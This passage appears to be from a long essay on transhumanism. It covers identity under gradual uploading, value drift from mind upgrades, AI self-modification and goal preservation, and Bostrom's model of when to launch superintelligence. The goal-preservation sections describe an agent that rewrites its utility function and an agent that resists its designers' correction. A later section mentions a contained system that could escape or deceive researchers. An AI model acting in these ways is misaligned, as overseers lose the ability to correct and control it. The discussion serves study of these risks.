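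Chalmers first asks whether consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay as artificial neurons replaced biological ones. If it vanished with one replacement, we could keep dividing that replacement into smaller ones until a single neuron or less made the difference between a full inner life and none, which is very hard to believe. If it faded, some people would, for example, see only in black and white while sincerely describing colours, because each artificial neuron would still do exactly what the old one did. Chalmers finds it implausible that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience, and concludes that consciousness would stay. He assumes that a computer can imitate everything relevant that a neuron does. Philosophers who think that consciousness is essentially biological can also accept that it would vanish or fade, but they then have to explain why that isn't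 as strange as it looks.

He then asks whether the conscious being at the end would be the original person. He imagines a man called Dave, whose doctors replace 1 per cent of his brain each month for 100 months:

1. No single month's replacement turns Dave into somebody else.
2. If no single month's replacement does so, all hundred together don't either.

Therefore the person who runs entirely on artificial parts after 100 months is Dave.

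Anyone who denies that Dave survives each month has to say that he died in one of them. We could then divide that month's work into smaller steps until we had to say that replacing a single neuron killed him, but we all lose neurons and survive. Someone could instead say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave survives almost completely from each month to the next but hardly at all over the hundred. Chalmers answers that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would then be gradually killing us too.

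The argument is about exact replacements, but an upgrade is supposed to change something. Dave's new parts do just what the old ones did, so apart from ordinary forgetting he keeps all his memories and character, and his psychological connectedness doesn't fade. Chalmers thinks a person could also survive having her mind completely redesigned, if this were done one component at a time and each stage had reasonable psychological continuity with the last. But connectedness can disappear under those conditions. On Parfit's view, moving Dave into a computer without changing his mind would threaten less of what matters than making him steadily cleverer inside his own skull.

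Chalmers also asks why speed should matter. If Dave can survive replacement over several years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive it over hours, minutes, or even an instant, which would amount to a destructive scan and upload. Still, Chalmers is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but says he would hesitate before a destructive upload. A critic can reply that identity depends on the intermediate stages. Most people think a ship remains the same ship if sailors replace its planks over many years, but that a second ship built to the same plans is a new one.

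### The problem of two copies

Schneider, who later developed her objections in the book *Artificial You* (2019), denies that anyone could survive a sudden upload. She adapts a story of Parfit's in which a scanner records how an astronaut's brain is configured and destroys it, and machines on a distant planet rebuild it from new matter. If the scanner had left the astronaut alive on Earth, the woman on the planet would clearly have been someone else. Schneider argues that the woman must also be someone else when the scanner destroys the original, because who you are can't depend on whether some other creature lives or dies. If she is right, Chalmers can't extend his conclusion from gradual to instant uploading. He discusses a similar argument and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

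Schneider also tries to use the duplicate to argue against gradual replacement. A patient whose neurons are all artificial consists of new matter, like the woman on the planet, so Schneider concludes that he is a replica too. Since it would be absurd to name the percentage at which the original patient ceased to exist, she thinks patternism must be mistaken. If this patient is a replica, one of Chalmers's two premises about Dave is false. But the comparison is weak, because the woman got all her matter at once, while the patient got his in small amounts that joined a working brain. Our bodies also replace most of their atoms over the years, and nobody concludes that adults are replicas of the children they were. The difficulty of naming a percentage also applies to everyone who thinks the patient died along the way, not just to patternists.

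Olson takes the problem of copies further. If engineers can send the information in your brain to one computer, they can send it to two, and nothing would make one of the resulting people you rather than the other. They can't both be you, because there are two of them. A common reply is that you survive only if exactly one person is psychologically continuous with you. But then a scan that did your brain no damage could still end your existence. If Martians secretly copied your mind to a computer while you were talking, two people would be psychologically continuous with you, so neither would be you, even though one of them would carry on talking with your memories.

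In one of Olson's examples, the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain and wants to make a replica that can answer its questions, but doesn't want to bring back the man himself. The Austrian society has the same scan and wants the real Wittgenstein back. Both societies would have to do exactly the same thing. On the view that transhumanists need, bringing Wittgenstein back would be no different from making a copy of him.

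Olson thinks these puzzles come from a deeper problem. He argues that we are material things, and that a material thing can change all its parts over time but can't survive changing them all at once. You can't send a shoe or a dog by telegraph, and if he is right you can't send a person either. Some transhumanists answer that a person is a pattern, which could exist in two computers just as *Moby-Dick* exists in many copies. Two uploads would then be one person. Olson replies that patterns don't change and therefore can't think. When we move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square doesn't become round. People do change, so at most they are things that have patterns.

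Gradual replacement avoids much of this. Some of Dave's matter carries over from each month to the next, and Olson admits that a troubling case of copying would be harder to construct. Thomas Hobbes imagined a man who kept all of a ship's old planks as they were replaced and then put them back together. Similarly, if a surgeon kept Dave's old neurons alive and reassembled them after the hundredth month, two people could claim to be Dave, one because of his unbroken history and the other because of his original matter. Animalists would object separately if the process took Dave out of his living body, but they might accept an artificial cerebrum inside it, since a living animal can have an artificial heart.

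Parfit considered cases with two survivors and drew a different conclusion. Suppose surgeons put each half of your brain into a different body, and each half can support your whole mind. Parfit thought that you would survive if only one transplant worked, and that a second success could hardly make the outcome as bad as death. Yet you can't be identical to two people. He concluded that psychological connectedness and continuity matter, rather than identity, and you would have both with each survivor. He also thought that any cause of this connectedness and continuity would do, so the astronaut's replica would be about as good for her as ordinary survival, even though it might not be her.

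Olson's view of identity may not be a strong reason to reject uploading. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022), he asks whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it can't move us to a computer. According to Gurba's *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* (2023), Olson and David Shoemaker argue that being numerically the same individual is irrelevant to self-concern and moral responsibility. Gurba disagrees, but if Olson and Shoemaker are right, an animalist could believe that she will die in the scanner and still care about her upload much as she cares about herself.

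### Slow change and new hardware

Parfit's two relations help explain why Bostrom thinks a person can survive great changes that are gradual and build on what she already has. Gradual change keeps the chain unbroken, and adding capacities without removing old ones slows the loss of connections. It is harder to see how free choice, which Bostrom also wants, helps a person survive. If someone secretly gave a woman the same upgrade against her will, she would have the same body and brain as if she had agreed, and nearly the same memories and character, so all four accounts imply that she would be just as likely to survive. Upgrading her without her consent would wrong her, and the change might fit poorly with the story of her life, but it wouldn't make her a different person.

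Some gradualists hope to become enormous minds eventually, but think that anyone who turned them into one tonight would kill them and put something else in their place. Other transhumanists have no attachment to biology and would leave their bodies as soon as a computer could run their minds. The two attitudes are compatible because how fast a mind changes is a separate question from what it runs on. A person could choose to move to a computer and then insist on developing slowly.

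Gradualists still have to explain why slowness helps. If a sudden transformation is death because so little of the person remains, a slow one that ends in the same place leaves just as little. The best answer is that the person at each stage of the slow route is closely connected to the person a few years before and a few years after. The person upgrading gets to live through all the stages in between, and nobody loses everything at any one moment. That is a good reason to prefer the slow route, but it gives the person at the beginning only a weak reason to care about reaching the end.

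*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* describes a related difficulty for transhumanists, who usually explain how we could survive as posthumans by saying that identity is just a matter of patterns. This departs from our ordinary idea of survival, so they also have to explain why we should want it. Parfit found his own view consoling because it made him care less about his death. Someone who accepted his reasons for thinking that an upload is about as good as survival might no longer mind dying enough to want one.

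Other people seem untroubled by such doubts. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, 43 per cent of respondents said they cared as much about who they would be in 200 years, after a destructive upload, as about who they are today. The survey's author found this baffling and called the data messy. People who answer surveys about cryonics are also probably unusually hopeful about such futures.

### What experiments could settle

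Doctors could test part of premise 3 by replacing a small area of someone's brain and checking whether she could still reason, remember her childhood and recognize her friends, and whether she noticed any difference. If she failed, that would be strong evidence against the method. If she passed, it would show that the new part supported the same functions and the same reports about her experience, but it wouldn't prove that she was still conscious or still the same person. An exact functional duplicate would say the same things whether or not it was conscious, because it does whatever the original would have done. Chalmers expects most people to be convinced once their friends and relatives have had partial replacements and seem like themselves. He is probably right, but they would be relying on the same behavioural evidence.

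No experiment could tell us which relation a person should care about. An animalist and a follower of Parfit could agree on every fact about Dave's neurons, memories and artificial parts, and still disagree about whether he had died and whether it mattered. Philosophers therefore rely heavily on judgements about imaginary cases, which may depend on how the case is described. Bernard Williams (1970) described what seems to be the same procedure in two ways. In one version, two people appear to exchange bodies, and readers tend to think that each person goes where their memories go. In the other, someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, after replacing your memories with another person's. Most people would still be terrified, as if they expected to stay with their bodies. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* traces to Williams the idea that cognitive biases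 distort such judgements, which would be a reason to distrust them.

There may also be no deeper fact about survival to discover, a possibility Chalmers takes seriously. If ordinary survival from one day to the next consists only of physical, causal and psychological links, an upload that lacked some of the physical ones might be nearly as good. People who aren't sure could put off the question by choosing small changes to their living brains, spread over many years, that leave their memories intact. They would have to decide only when someone offered to replace the brain itself.

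## Do a person's values survive the upgrades?

A person might live through every upgrade, remember her whole life, and still end up wanting things that would have horrified her at the start. Premise 4 of the stepwise argument assumes that this doesn't happen. The blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (Alexander, 2012) illustrates how it could. Somebody offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, and he refuses because he doesn't want people to die. He then gets an offer of a million dollars to take a pill that would make him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. With 99 per cent of his pacifism he would behave much as he does now, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

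Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would go down to 95 per cent and no further. But the 95 per cent Gandhi decides about the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose that Gandhi always counts a fall of n points from his current level as a harm worth $100,000 × n². One pill then does $100,000 of harm and earns him $1 million. Five pills do $2.5 million of harm and earn $5 million, a net gain of $2.5 million. Six would net him only $2.4 million, so he plans to stop at five.

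| Pills | Money earned | Harm, as the original Gandhi counts it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5 million | $2.5 million | +$2.5 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $10 million | 0 |
| 20 | $20 million | $40 million | −$20 million |
| 100 | $100 million | $1,000 million | −$900 million |

But after each pill, Gandhi measures the next loss against his current values, so every new pill looks to him like a gain of $900,000. After a hundred pills he is rich and has no objection to murder. If he had kept measuring against his original values, he would have stopped at five pills without any help.

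Since he won't, Alexander suggests he commit himself in advance. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills, which would work only if the pills didn't affect his honesty. If he doubted that he would keep it, he could leave his most prized possessions with a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. On the figures above, the 95 per cent Gandhi can gain at most $2.5 million by going on, so he will stop if he still values the possessions at more than that. If he had no way to bind himself, he would do better to refuse the first pill, because taking it leads to all the others. The commitment therefore lets him safely accept $2.5 million that he would otherwise have to refuse.

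Value drift is a change in what someone cares about that she would not have approved beforehand. Gandhi's fall from 100 to 95 doesn't count as drift, because the original Gandhi agreed to it, but any further fall does. Alexander thinks slopes like this exist wherever a decision also changes people's willingness or ability to oppose later decisions. Upgrades to the mind could easily do that, and they would be harder to manage than the pills. Gandhi knows what each pill does, but no surgeon can tell a patient by what percentage an implant will reduce her kindness, so she wouldn't know where to put the boundary or when she had crossed it.

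### Why an agent would protect its goals

A computer program that can rewrite its own code is in Gandhi's position. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions, the rules that score how good outcomes are, from modification. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would destroy its book collection, which is a terrible outcome by the agent's present standards, so it has a strong reason to stop the arsonist. The reason is purely practical, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its later self is still pursuing it.

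Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might make itself vengeful, for example, so that others would believe its threats. People are a larger exception, because they have desires about their own desires. A smoker may wish to lose her craving, and a jealous man may wish he trusted his wife. So someone who protects her values will sometimes want to change her desires.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when Omohundro's argument holds. In their example, a program plays chess by typing moves and gets a reward between 0 and 1 each turn. A bug lets it instead type a command that replaces its utility function with one that scores every situation 1, the maximum. Whether the program uses the command depends on how it predicts its later behaviour and which utility function it uses to score the future.

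The program multiplies each reward by a factor γ for every turn of delay, so later rewards count for less and an average score of r per turn is worth r/(1 − γ) in total. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program averages 0.5 per turn while its goal is to win at chess, but 0.1 after it loses that goal.

| Type of agent | Goal it uses to score the future | Play it predicts after the rewrite | Value of leaving its goal alone | Value of rewriting it |
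|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Doesn't matter | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As good as now | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Bad | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal at once. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and it might be hard for people to stop. The ignorant agent has no preference about changing its goal and might do so by accident. The realistic agent refuses to change its goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved something similar for agents that change themselves only when they expect a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent stays safe even if it breaks ties at random, because it never chooses a change that would make it do worse by its original goal.

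People can make the same mistakes. A woman who accepts an upgrade because she will be content afterwards reasons like the hedonistic agent. If she assumes that a smarter version of herself would still want what she wants now, she reasons like the ignorant agent.

Being realistic also has drawbacks. If the designers gave the agent the wrong goal, it would resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its goal to improve as it learned more, it might rewrite itself to stop learning. Similarly, a realistic twenty-year-old would have reason to stop her values from changing. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, but someone considering a new kind of brain surgery doesn't know that.

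### Trusting a successor that reasons as you do

The realistic agent needs a way to tell whether its successor will be safe, and the strictest is to demand a proof. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) found in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* that an agent that demands this proof can't fully trust a successor that reasons just as it does.

The difficulty comes from a theorem that the mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Imagine a program that proves statements from fixed rules. It would be natural to let it assume that whatever it can prove is true. But with this assumption it could prove anything, including that the moon is cheese. Let L be the sentence "If this program can prove L, the moon is cheese." The program can then reason as follows:

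1. Suppose I can prove L. Then I can also prove that I can prove L, since checking a proof is routine.
2. Putting those two together, I can prove that the moon is cheese. So if I can prove L, I can prove that the moon is cheese.
3. By assumption, if I can prove that the moon is cheese, then it is.
4. So if I can prove L, the moon is cheese.
5. But that is L, and I have just proved it.

Therefore the moon is cheese.

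The fault is in step 3. A consistent program can trust a specific proof it has checked, but it can't adopt a general rule that all its proofs are sound.

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses a simple model to show why this matters for successors. People either ask a program whether it would like some chocolate, or show it another program's code and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. The program wins if it says yes to chocolate and every successor it accepts does too, as does every successor they accept, and so on. Suppose it accepts a successor only if it can prove that the successor will win. When shown an exact copy of itself, it can prove that the copy would accept only programs the copy can prove will win. But to conclude that those programs would win, it would need the general rule that its own kind of proof is sound, which it can't have, so it rejects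 the copy.

An agent could accept a successor with weaker rules of proof, since a stronger system can show that a weaker one is sound. But each generation would then be weaker than the last, until no strength was left. The agent could also avoid the problem by checking each of the successor's actions in advance, but if it can predict everything the successor will do, the successor is no cleverer than it is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round the obstacle, but didn't offer any of them as a design for a real agent.

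The obstacle may matter less for agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a later agent if, given the opportunity, it would not choose to modify that agent. They note that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketch conditions in which an agent that reasons this way would never prefer to rewrite itself. They acknowledge that in one version, the agent settles all its future actions in a single calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. Another version, they say, relies on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

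Their definition of trust suits people as well as machines. It describes the trust a parent hopes to have in a grown child, the trust people would need to have in a superintelligence before giving it any power, and the trust a woman needs to have in the person she will be after an upgrade. In each case, one agent has to judge another whose reasoning it can't fully follow. People trust their friends without proof, and ordinary evidence may be enough for one modest upgrade. But for an uploaded mind that altered itself a billion times to have a 99 per cent chance of keeping its values, the risk from each change would have to be about one in 100 billion, and no amount of testing could establish that.

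### What altered brains show

Doctors have already changed what some people care about, usually by accident. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a device under the skin that sends regular pulses. The treatment is mostly used for Parkinson's disease, to relieve stiffness and tremor. Lewis, Maier and colleagues (2015) asked patients and their caregivers whether it had changed the patient's personality. Six of 27 patients said it had, as did 10 of 23 caregivers, about twice the proportion. This is what one would expect if people are poor judges of changes in their own personality. But the caregivers' lives had changed too, and some of them may have mistaken the effects of that for a change in the patient.

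Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 patients with Parkinson's before and after deep brain stimulation surgery. Nearly all could move much better afterwards, but 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working went back to their jobs. These people may have acquired new values, or recovery may have given them the energy to act on old ones, for example by leaving a marriage they had been unhappy in for years.

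In a stranger case, a Dutch man received deep brain stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014). He had always liked the Rolling Stones and Dutch popular songs. A few months after the operation he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, fell in love with the music, and from then on played almost nothing else. Whenever the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is only one patient, but the change came and went with the current, so it is hard to attribute to age or experience.

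Studies of drugs have much larger samples. Weintraub, Koester and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients with Parkinson's, some of whom took dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate the brain's chemical signal dopamine. About 17 per cent of those taking them had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 7 per cent of the others. They assessed each patient only once, so the groups may have differed in other ways. However, doctors often see such problems fade when they reduce the dose.

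The evidence has serious limits. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) reviewed more than 1,500 articles about deep brain stimulation and changes to personality or the self, and found that many discussed such changes but very few had gathered evidence of them. Changes are also hard to attribute to the device, because Parkinson's itself can alter personality and doctors usually reduce the patient's drugs after surgery. And a questionnaire about being outgoing or anxious is a poor measure of values. The studies do establish that a device designed to steady someone's hands can affect what he wants. Engineers trying to improve thinking would be working closer to the circuits involved in motivation. Yudkowsky's warning that the parts of the brain depend on one another applies to motives as much as to abilities.

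### Small differences and great power

Yudkowsky has long argued that human values have many parts, and that a superintelligence that lacked one of them might create a worthless future. If it shared all our values except our dislike of boredom, it might find the single best experience and repeat it for ever. AI safety researchers often use a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, as the extreme case of a powerful agent with the wrong values. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) responds to Robin Hanson's complaint that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other", and asks "Who isn't a paperclipper?" If small differences in values become enormous under extreme power, the same should be true of the differences between two humans. So if the usual argument for fearing AI is sound, it gives each of us some reason to fear other people, and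 to fear what we might become ourselves.

How much a difference in values matters depends on the kind of difference. Suppose two people both want the world to contain art and wilderness, and each judges a world by adding up the weighted amounts of the two. The first gives art a weight of 0.51 and wilderness 0.49, and the second does the reverse. Given complete control, the first would build museums everywhere. The second would still think that world 96 per cent as good (0.49/0.51) as the one she would have made. But if she instead multiplied the amounts of art and wilderness together, because she thinks each is worthless without the other, a world with no wilderness would be worth nothing to her.

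Most people seem to care about much the same things in different proportions, which makes Carlsmith's conclusion less alarming. But some disagreements resemble the second case. Today, two people could disagree about whether emulated minds are conscious and still be good friends. If one of them controlled a civilization of a trillion such minds, the other might think it was the greatest crime in history, or that no one in it was conscious.

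Premise 4 therefore gets harder to satisfy as a person gains power. If a shopkeeper comes to care slightly less about strangers, it hardly matters, because customers can go elsewhere and neighbours can call the police. The same change in someone with godlike power might determine how billions of people live.

### Values outside familiar conditions

A person's values might also fail without changing. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai compares human values to machine-learning systems, which often go wrong in conditions unlike those of their training. A program that learned to recognize cows from photographs of fields, for example, may miss a cow on a beach. Dai sees no reason to think that human values are free of such faults. *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a person as a badly designed AI that is "full of security holes" and safe only because it has passed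 tests on a very narrow range of inputs. A mild example is our liking for sugar, which was useful when sweet things were rare and ripe but serves us badly in a supermarket.

Dai worries that even an aligned AI could corrupt people in this way while trying to help. It might search for whatever they liked best and find something addictive. Or, when they asked for moral advice, it might come up with an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also worries that someone could do such things deliberately.

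For a person who upgrades, the unfamiliar conditions would include her own abilities. Human kindness developed among people who could recognize one another, needed one another's help and would all be dead within decades. A being who needed nobody, and could simulate her friends when they were busy, would be outside the range in which anyone has tested human kindness. The nearest test so far is probably the behaviour of absolute rulers, and it isn't encouraging. (People who become absolute rulers may have been ruthless to begin with, so the test is a poor one.)

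This weakens the usual defence of upgrading, which is that the person will keep the same basic values. Even if she does, she might still reach bad answers to questions that no human has faced.

### How much a human starting point is worth

An upgraded human at least starts with human values, whereas an AI starts with whatever its training produced. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they call humans "pre-aligned". This is a real advantage, but repeated upgrades can erode it. Suppose we could measure distance from a person's original values, and that each upgrade moved her values by 1 point while a certain AI started 10 points away. If the upgrades pushed in random directions, she would typically be √n points away after n upgrades, so she would need about 100 to drift as far as the AI, or 10 if they all pushed in the same direction.

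Successive upgrades might well shift a person's values in the same direction. Buyers will want to be more productive and less troubled, and the companies selling upgrades will want returning customers. If each upgrade tended even slightly to weaken guilt or strengthen ambition, the changes would add up over time.

Going slowly helps if people use the time to correct mistakes. Suppose that every upgrade pushes a woman's values 1 point in the same direction, and that after each one a trusted friend finds and reverses half the drift. If he compares her with the person she was at the start, her distance from that person never reaches 2 points, because he reverses more as the distance grows. But if he compares her only with the person she was before the latest upgrade, he reverses just half a point each time, and after a hundred upgrades she is 50 points away. So the record of what she was like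 at the beginning matters more than the care anyone takes over a single step. The friend also has to stay roughly as he was, because if they upgrade together, neither will notice the drift.

Being able to reverse an upgrade helps only if the upgraded person wants to go back. Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 65-year-old Dutchman with Parkinson's whose brain stimulator let him move again but made him manic, and he ran up heavy debts. His doctors could not find a setting that avoided this. With the stimulator off, he was calm and mentally competent, but bedridden. They asked him in that state which he preferred. He chose to have it on, and agreed to live in a psychiatric hospital.

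### Telling growth from corruption

Someone who never let her values change could never improve them. John Newton was 25 when he first captained a slave ship, and 62 or 63 when he published a pamphlet against the slave trade. If he had bound himself at 25, as Alexander recommends to Gandhi, he would have locked in the outlook of a slave trader. Our own values may also have faults we can't see. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. For example, we may care much more about our relatives than about strangers just because ancestors who did so left more descendants. Dale and Saad say such arguments support drastic revisions to human values. A person who accepted those revisions would change a great deal, perhaps for the better.

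So we need to tell growth from corruption. A person's later approval of how she has changed is almost no evidence either way, because both growth and corruption would produce it. Newton at 63 thought he had improved, and so would the hundredth Gandhi.

The Dutch doctors had a better method. They brought back the patient's earlier self and asked him. An emulated person could do this more thoroughly by running a saved copy of her original self and explaining to it what she had become. If the copy was horrified, that would be a strong warning, though it might not be decisive, since an ordinary adult would also fail the standards she had at seven. The copy's approval wouldn't settle the matter either if the later self was far cleverer and knew exactly which arguments would persuade it. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has the same difficulty, because it too depends on judgements that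 the present person may be unable to follow. The Dutch patient's answer was also hard to interpret, because he was calm but unable to get out of bed when the doctors asked him.

How the change happened is often more informative. Newton had seen what happened on slave ships, and people who had never been aboard one could check his facts and follow his reasoning. An electric current changed the Johnny Cash enthusiast. That did no harm, but he had learned nothing about music that would give anyone else a reason to share his taste. If an upgraded woman says she no longer cares about animals, we can ask what she has found out. She might have discovered that insects feel nothing, and biologists could check that. If she can only report that the concern has gone, the upgrade has probably damaged something.

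This method fails when her reasons are too difficult for anyone else to understand. People could then compare her with others who had upgraded by different routes. If someone with edited genes, someone with an implant and an emulation all independently reached the same surprising moral view, they might have discovered something. If only one company's customers held it, the company's device would more likely be the cause. But agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all gained the same sort of power, because power might have corrupted them in the same way.

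People could also be stricter about some changes than others. A person whose upgrades left her more willing to accept correction would be fairly safe even if she was mistaken about much else. A person who wanted more power, fewer checks and a faster next upgrade might be right, but a corrupted person would want the same things. She could reasonably agree beforehand that if this happened, she would wait several years and let people who knew her at the start decide whether she should continue. This rule would sometimes delay someone who had become wiser. If she lived for thousands of years, the delay would matter little to her, but it would matter more to anyone who was dying and needed her help.

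## Should people now alive accept the risk of haste?

A woman of seventy who hopes to become posthuman probably needs a treatment for ageing within about fifteen years. If developing one in time would take a superintelligence, every year of delay makes it more likely that she will die first. Someone who cares equally about everyone who might ever live has much less reason to hurry. People who might be born ten thousand years from now would lose almost nothing if superintelligence arrived a few decades late, but they would never exist if it wiped out humanity.

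### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that slow technological progress forfeits enormous value, because a mature civilization could support vast numbers of good lives. But he concluded that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Suppose humanity could have a billion good years, all equally valuable. A one-year delay loses a billionth of that future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, 1 per cent of that future, which is as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose.

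This calculation is impersonal, meaning it includes people who may never be born. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, this view favours speed, because people alive now are at risk of dying in the next century and advanced technology might save them. The view also makes the long reflection look much less attractive, because that could last thousands of years.

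### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how long people now alive should want to delay superintelligence if only their own interests count. Since about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks critics are wrong to compare it to Russian roulette.

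He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. If superintelligence goes well, he expects medicine to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it now has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch lengthens the average life when

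(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

The figure is so high because the possible gain in lifespan is so large. A 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have. But the average would be the same if AI were certain to kill 97 people in every hundred and give the other three 1,400 years each. Hardly anyone would call that a good trade, so average lifespan can't be all that matters. Bostrom also notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die at once. In his later models, additional years are worth less to people who already have many.

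### The option of waiting

The 97 per cent figure compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait until the technology is safer. Suppose the risk of dying from a launch is 20 per cent today and will be 18 per cent next year, and that a person has a 1 per cent chance of dying of something else in the meantime. Her chance of surviving is 80 per cent if developers launch now and about 81 per cent (0.99 × 0.82) if they wait a year. She should want them to wait, even though today's risk is far below 97 per cent.

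In general, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share of people who will die in that year. In this example, the chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent, an increase of one fortieth, while one person in a hundred dies. Binder used a similar rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

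In Bostrom's basic model, safety research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. The table gives the waiting times that maximize average lifespan.

| Risk removed each year | 5 per cent risk today | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10 per cent | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
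| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 14.3 years for the top right entry, but a commenter recalculated it as about 31.4, which agrees with Bostrom's formula.) The waits are long when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily, because fast safety progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress often makes waiting pointless.

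These waits are probably too short, because the model uses a death rate of one person in forty each year. That rate gives an average of 40 remaining years, but it puts too many deaths in the near future. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but 1 per cent is more realistic for the next decade. At that rate, with a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about eight and a half years instead of eight months.

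Someone who counted all future generations could use much the same rule. For her, the relevant drawback of waiting is the chance that something other than AI destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance were one in a thousand each year, she would wait about 29 years. On these figures, her answer differs by about two decades from that of someone who counts only people now alive. The millions of years in *Astronomical Waste* might suggest a far larger gap.

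### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom makes the model more realistic in several ways. If people care 3 per cent less about each successive year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch at once. If additional years are worth less to people who already have many, the wait is 1.1 years. The quality of life makes less difference than one might expect, because once the benefit is large enough, living to receive it matters most.

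Bostrom's most important change is to divide the wait into two parts. Before superintelligence exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will still work. Once developers have built it but not released it, researchers can test it directly and perhaps use it to help. He expects safety research to advance very fast for some weeks or months at this stage, then slow down. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards superintelligence and then being ready to pause before full deployment, or as he puts it, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

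A fixed pause is not ideal if nobody knows how dangerous the system is. In another version, researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by a further fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail the test. Developers launch early if the tests go well and keep working if they don't. This is sensible, but it would help only if the people in charge were willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

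The plan also depends on researchers being able to keep the system contained while they study it. If it could escape or deceive them, the period Bostrom hopes will be the most productive would also be the most dangerous. Competition may also leave little time for a pause, because a leading developer can stop only until a rival catches up, and Bostrom thinks today's leads last only a few months. He worries that a government ban could push research into secret or military projects, or become permanent. He also shares Helm-Burger's worry that AI would leap ahead when a ban ended. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

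### Would success bring a long life?

The life extension Bostrom describes is plausible if a superintelligence is aligned and people let it work on medicine, but nobody knows whether it could make the human body last 1,400 years. The 97 per cent threshold is not very sensitive to this doubt. If a successful launch had only a one-in-ten chance of extending lives to 1,400 years and otherwise left people with 40 years, they would live 176 years on average, and a launch would lengthen the average life as long as the risk of death was below 77 per cent. If a successful launch were instead certain to add only 20 years to everyone's life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

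The treatment might also take time to reach people. Bostrom notes that medical innovations usually need long trials and then more years to spread around the world, though he makes this point about systems slightly weaker than AGI. If rejuvenation arrived ten years after a successful launch, someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year would have at most about a 35 per cent chance of living to receive it. So the people with the strongest reason to hurry might often die before they could benefit.

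Superintelligence could also lead to outcomes other than success or death. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* feared that a few powerful people would align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If 1,400 years of servitude were as bad as 1,400 years of freedom are good, each percentage point of servitude risk would cancel one percentage point of the chance of success. This objection doesn't necessarily favour delay, though, because technical safety research might make an AI more obedient without making its owners any kinder.

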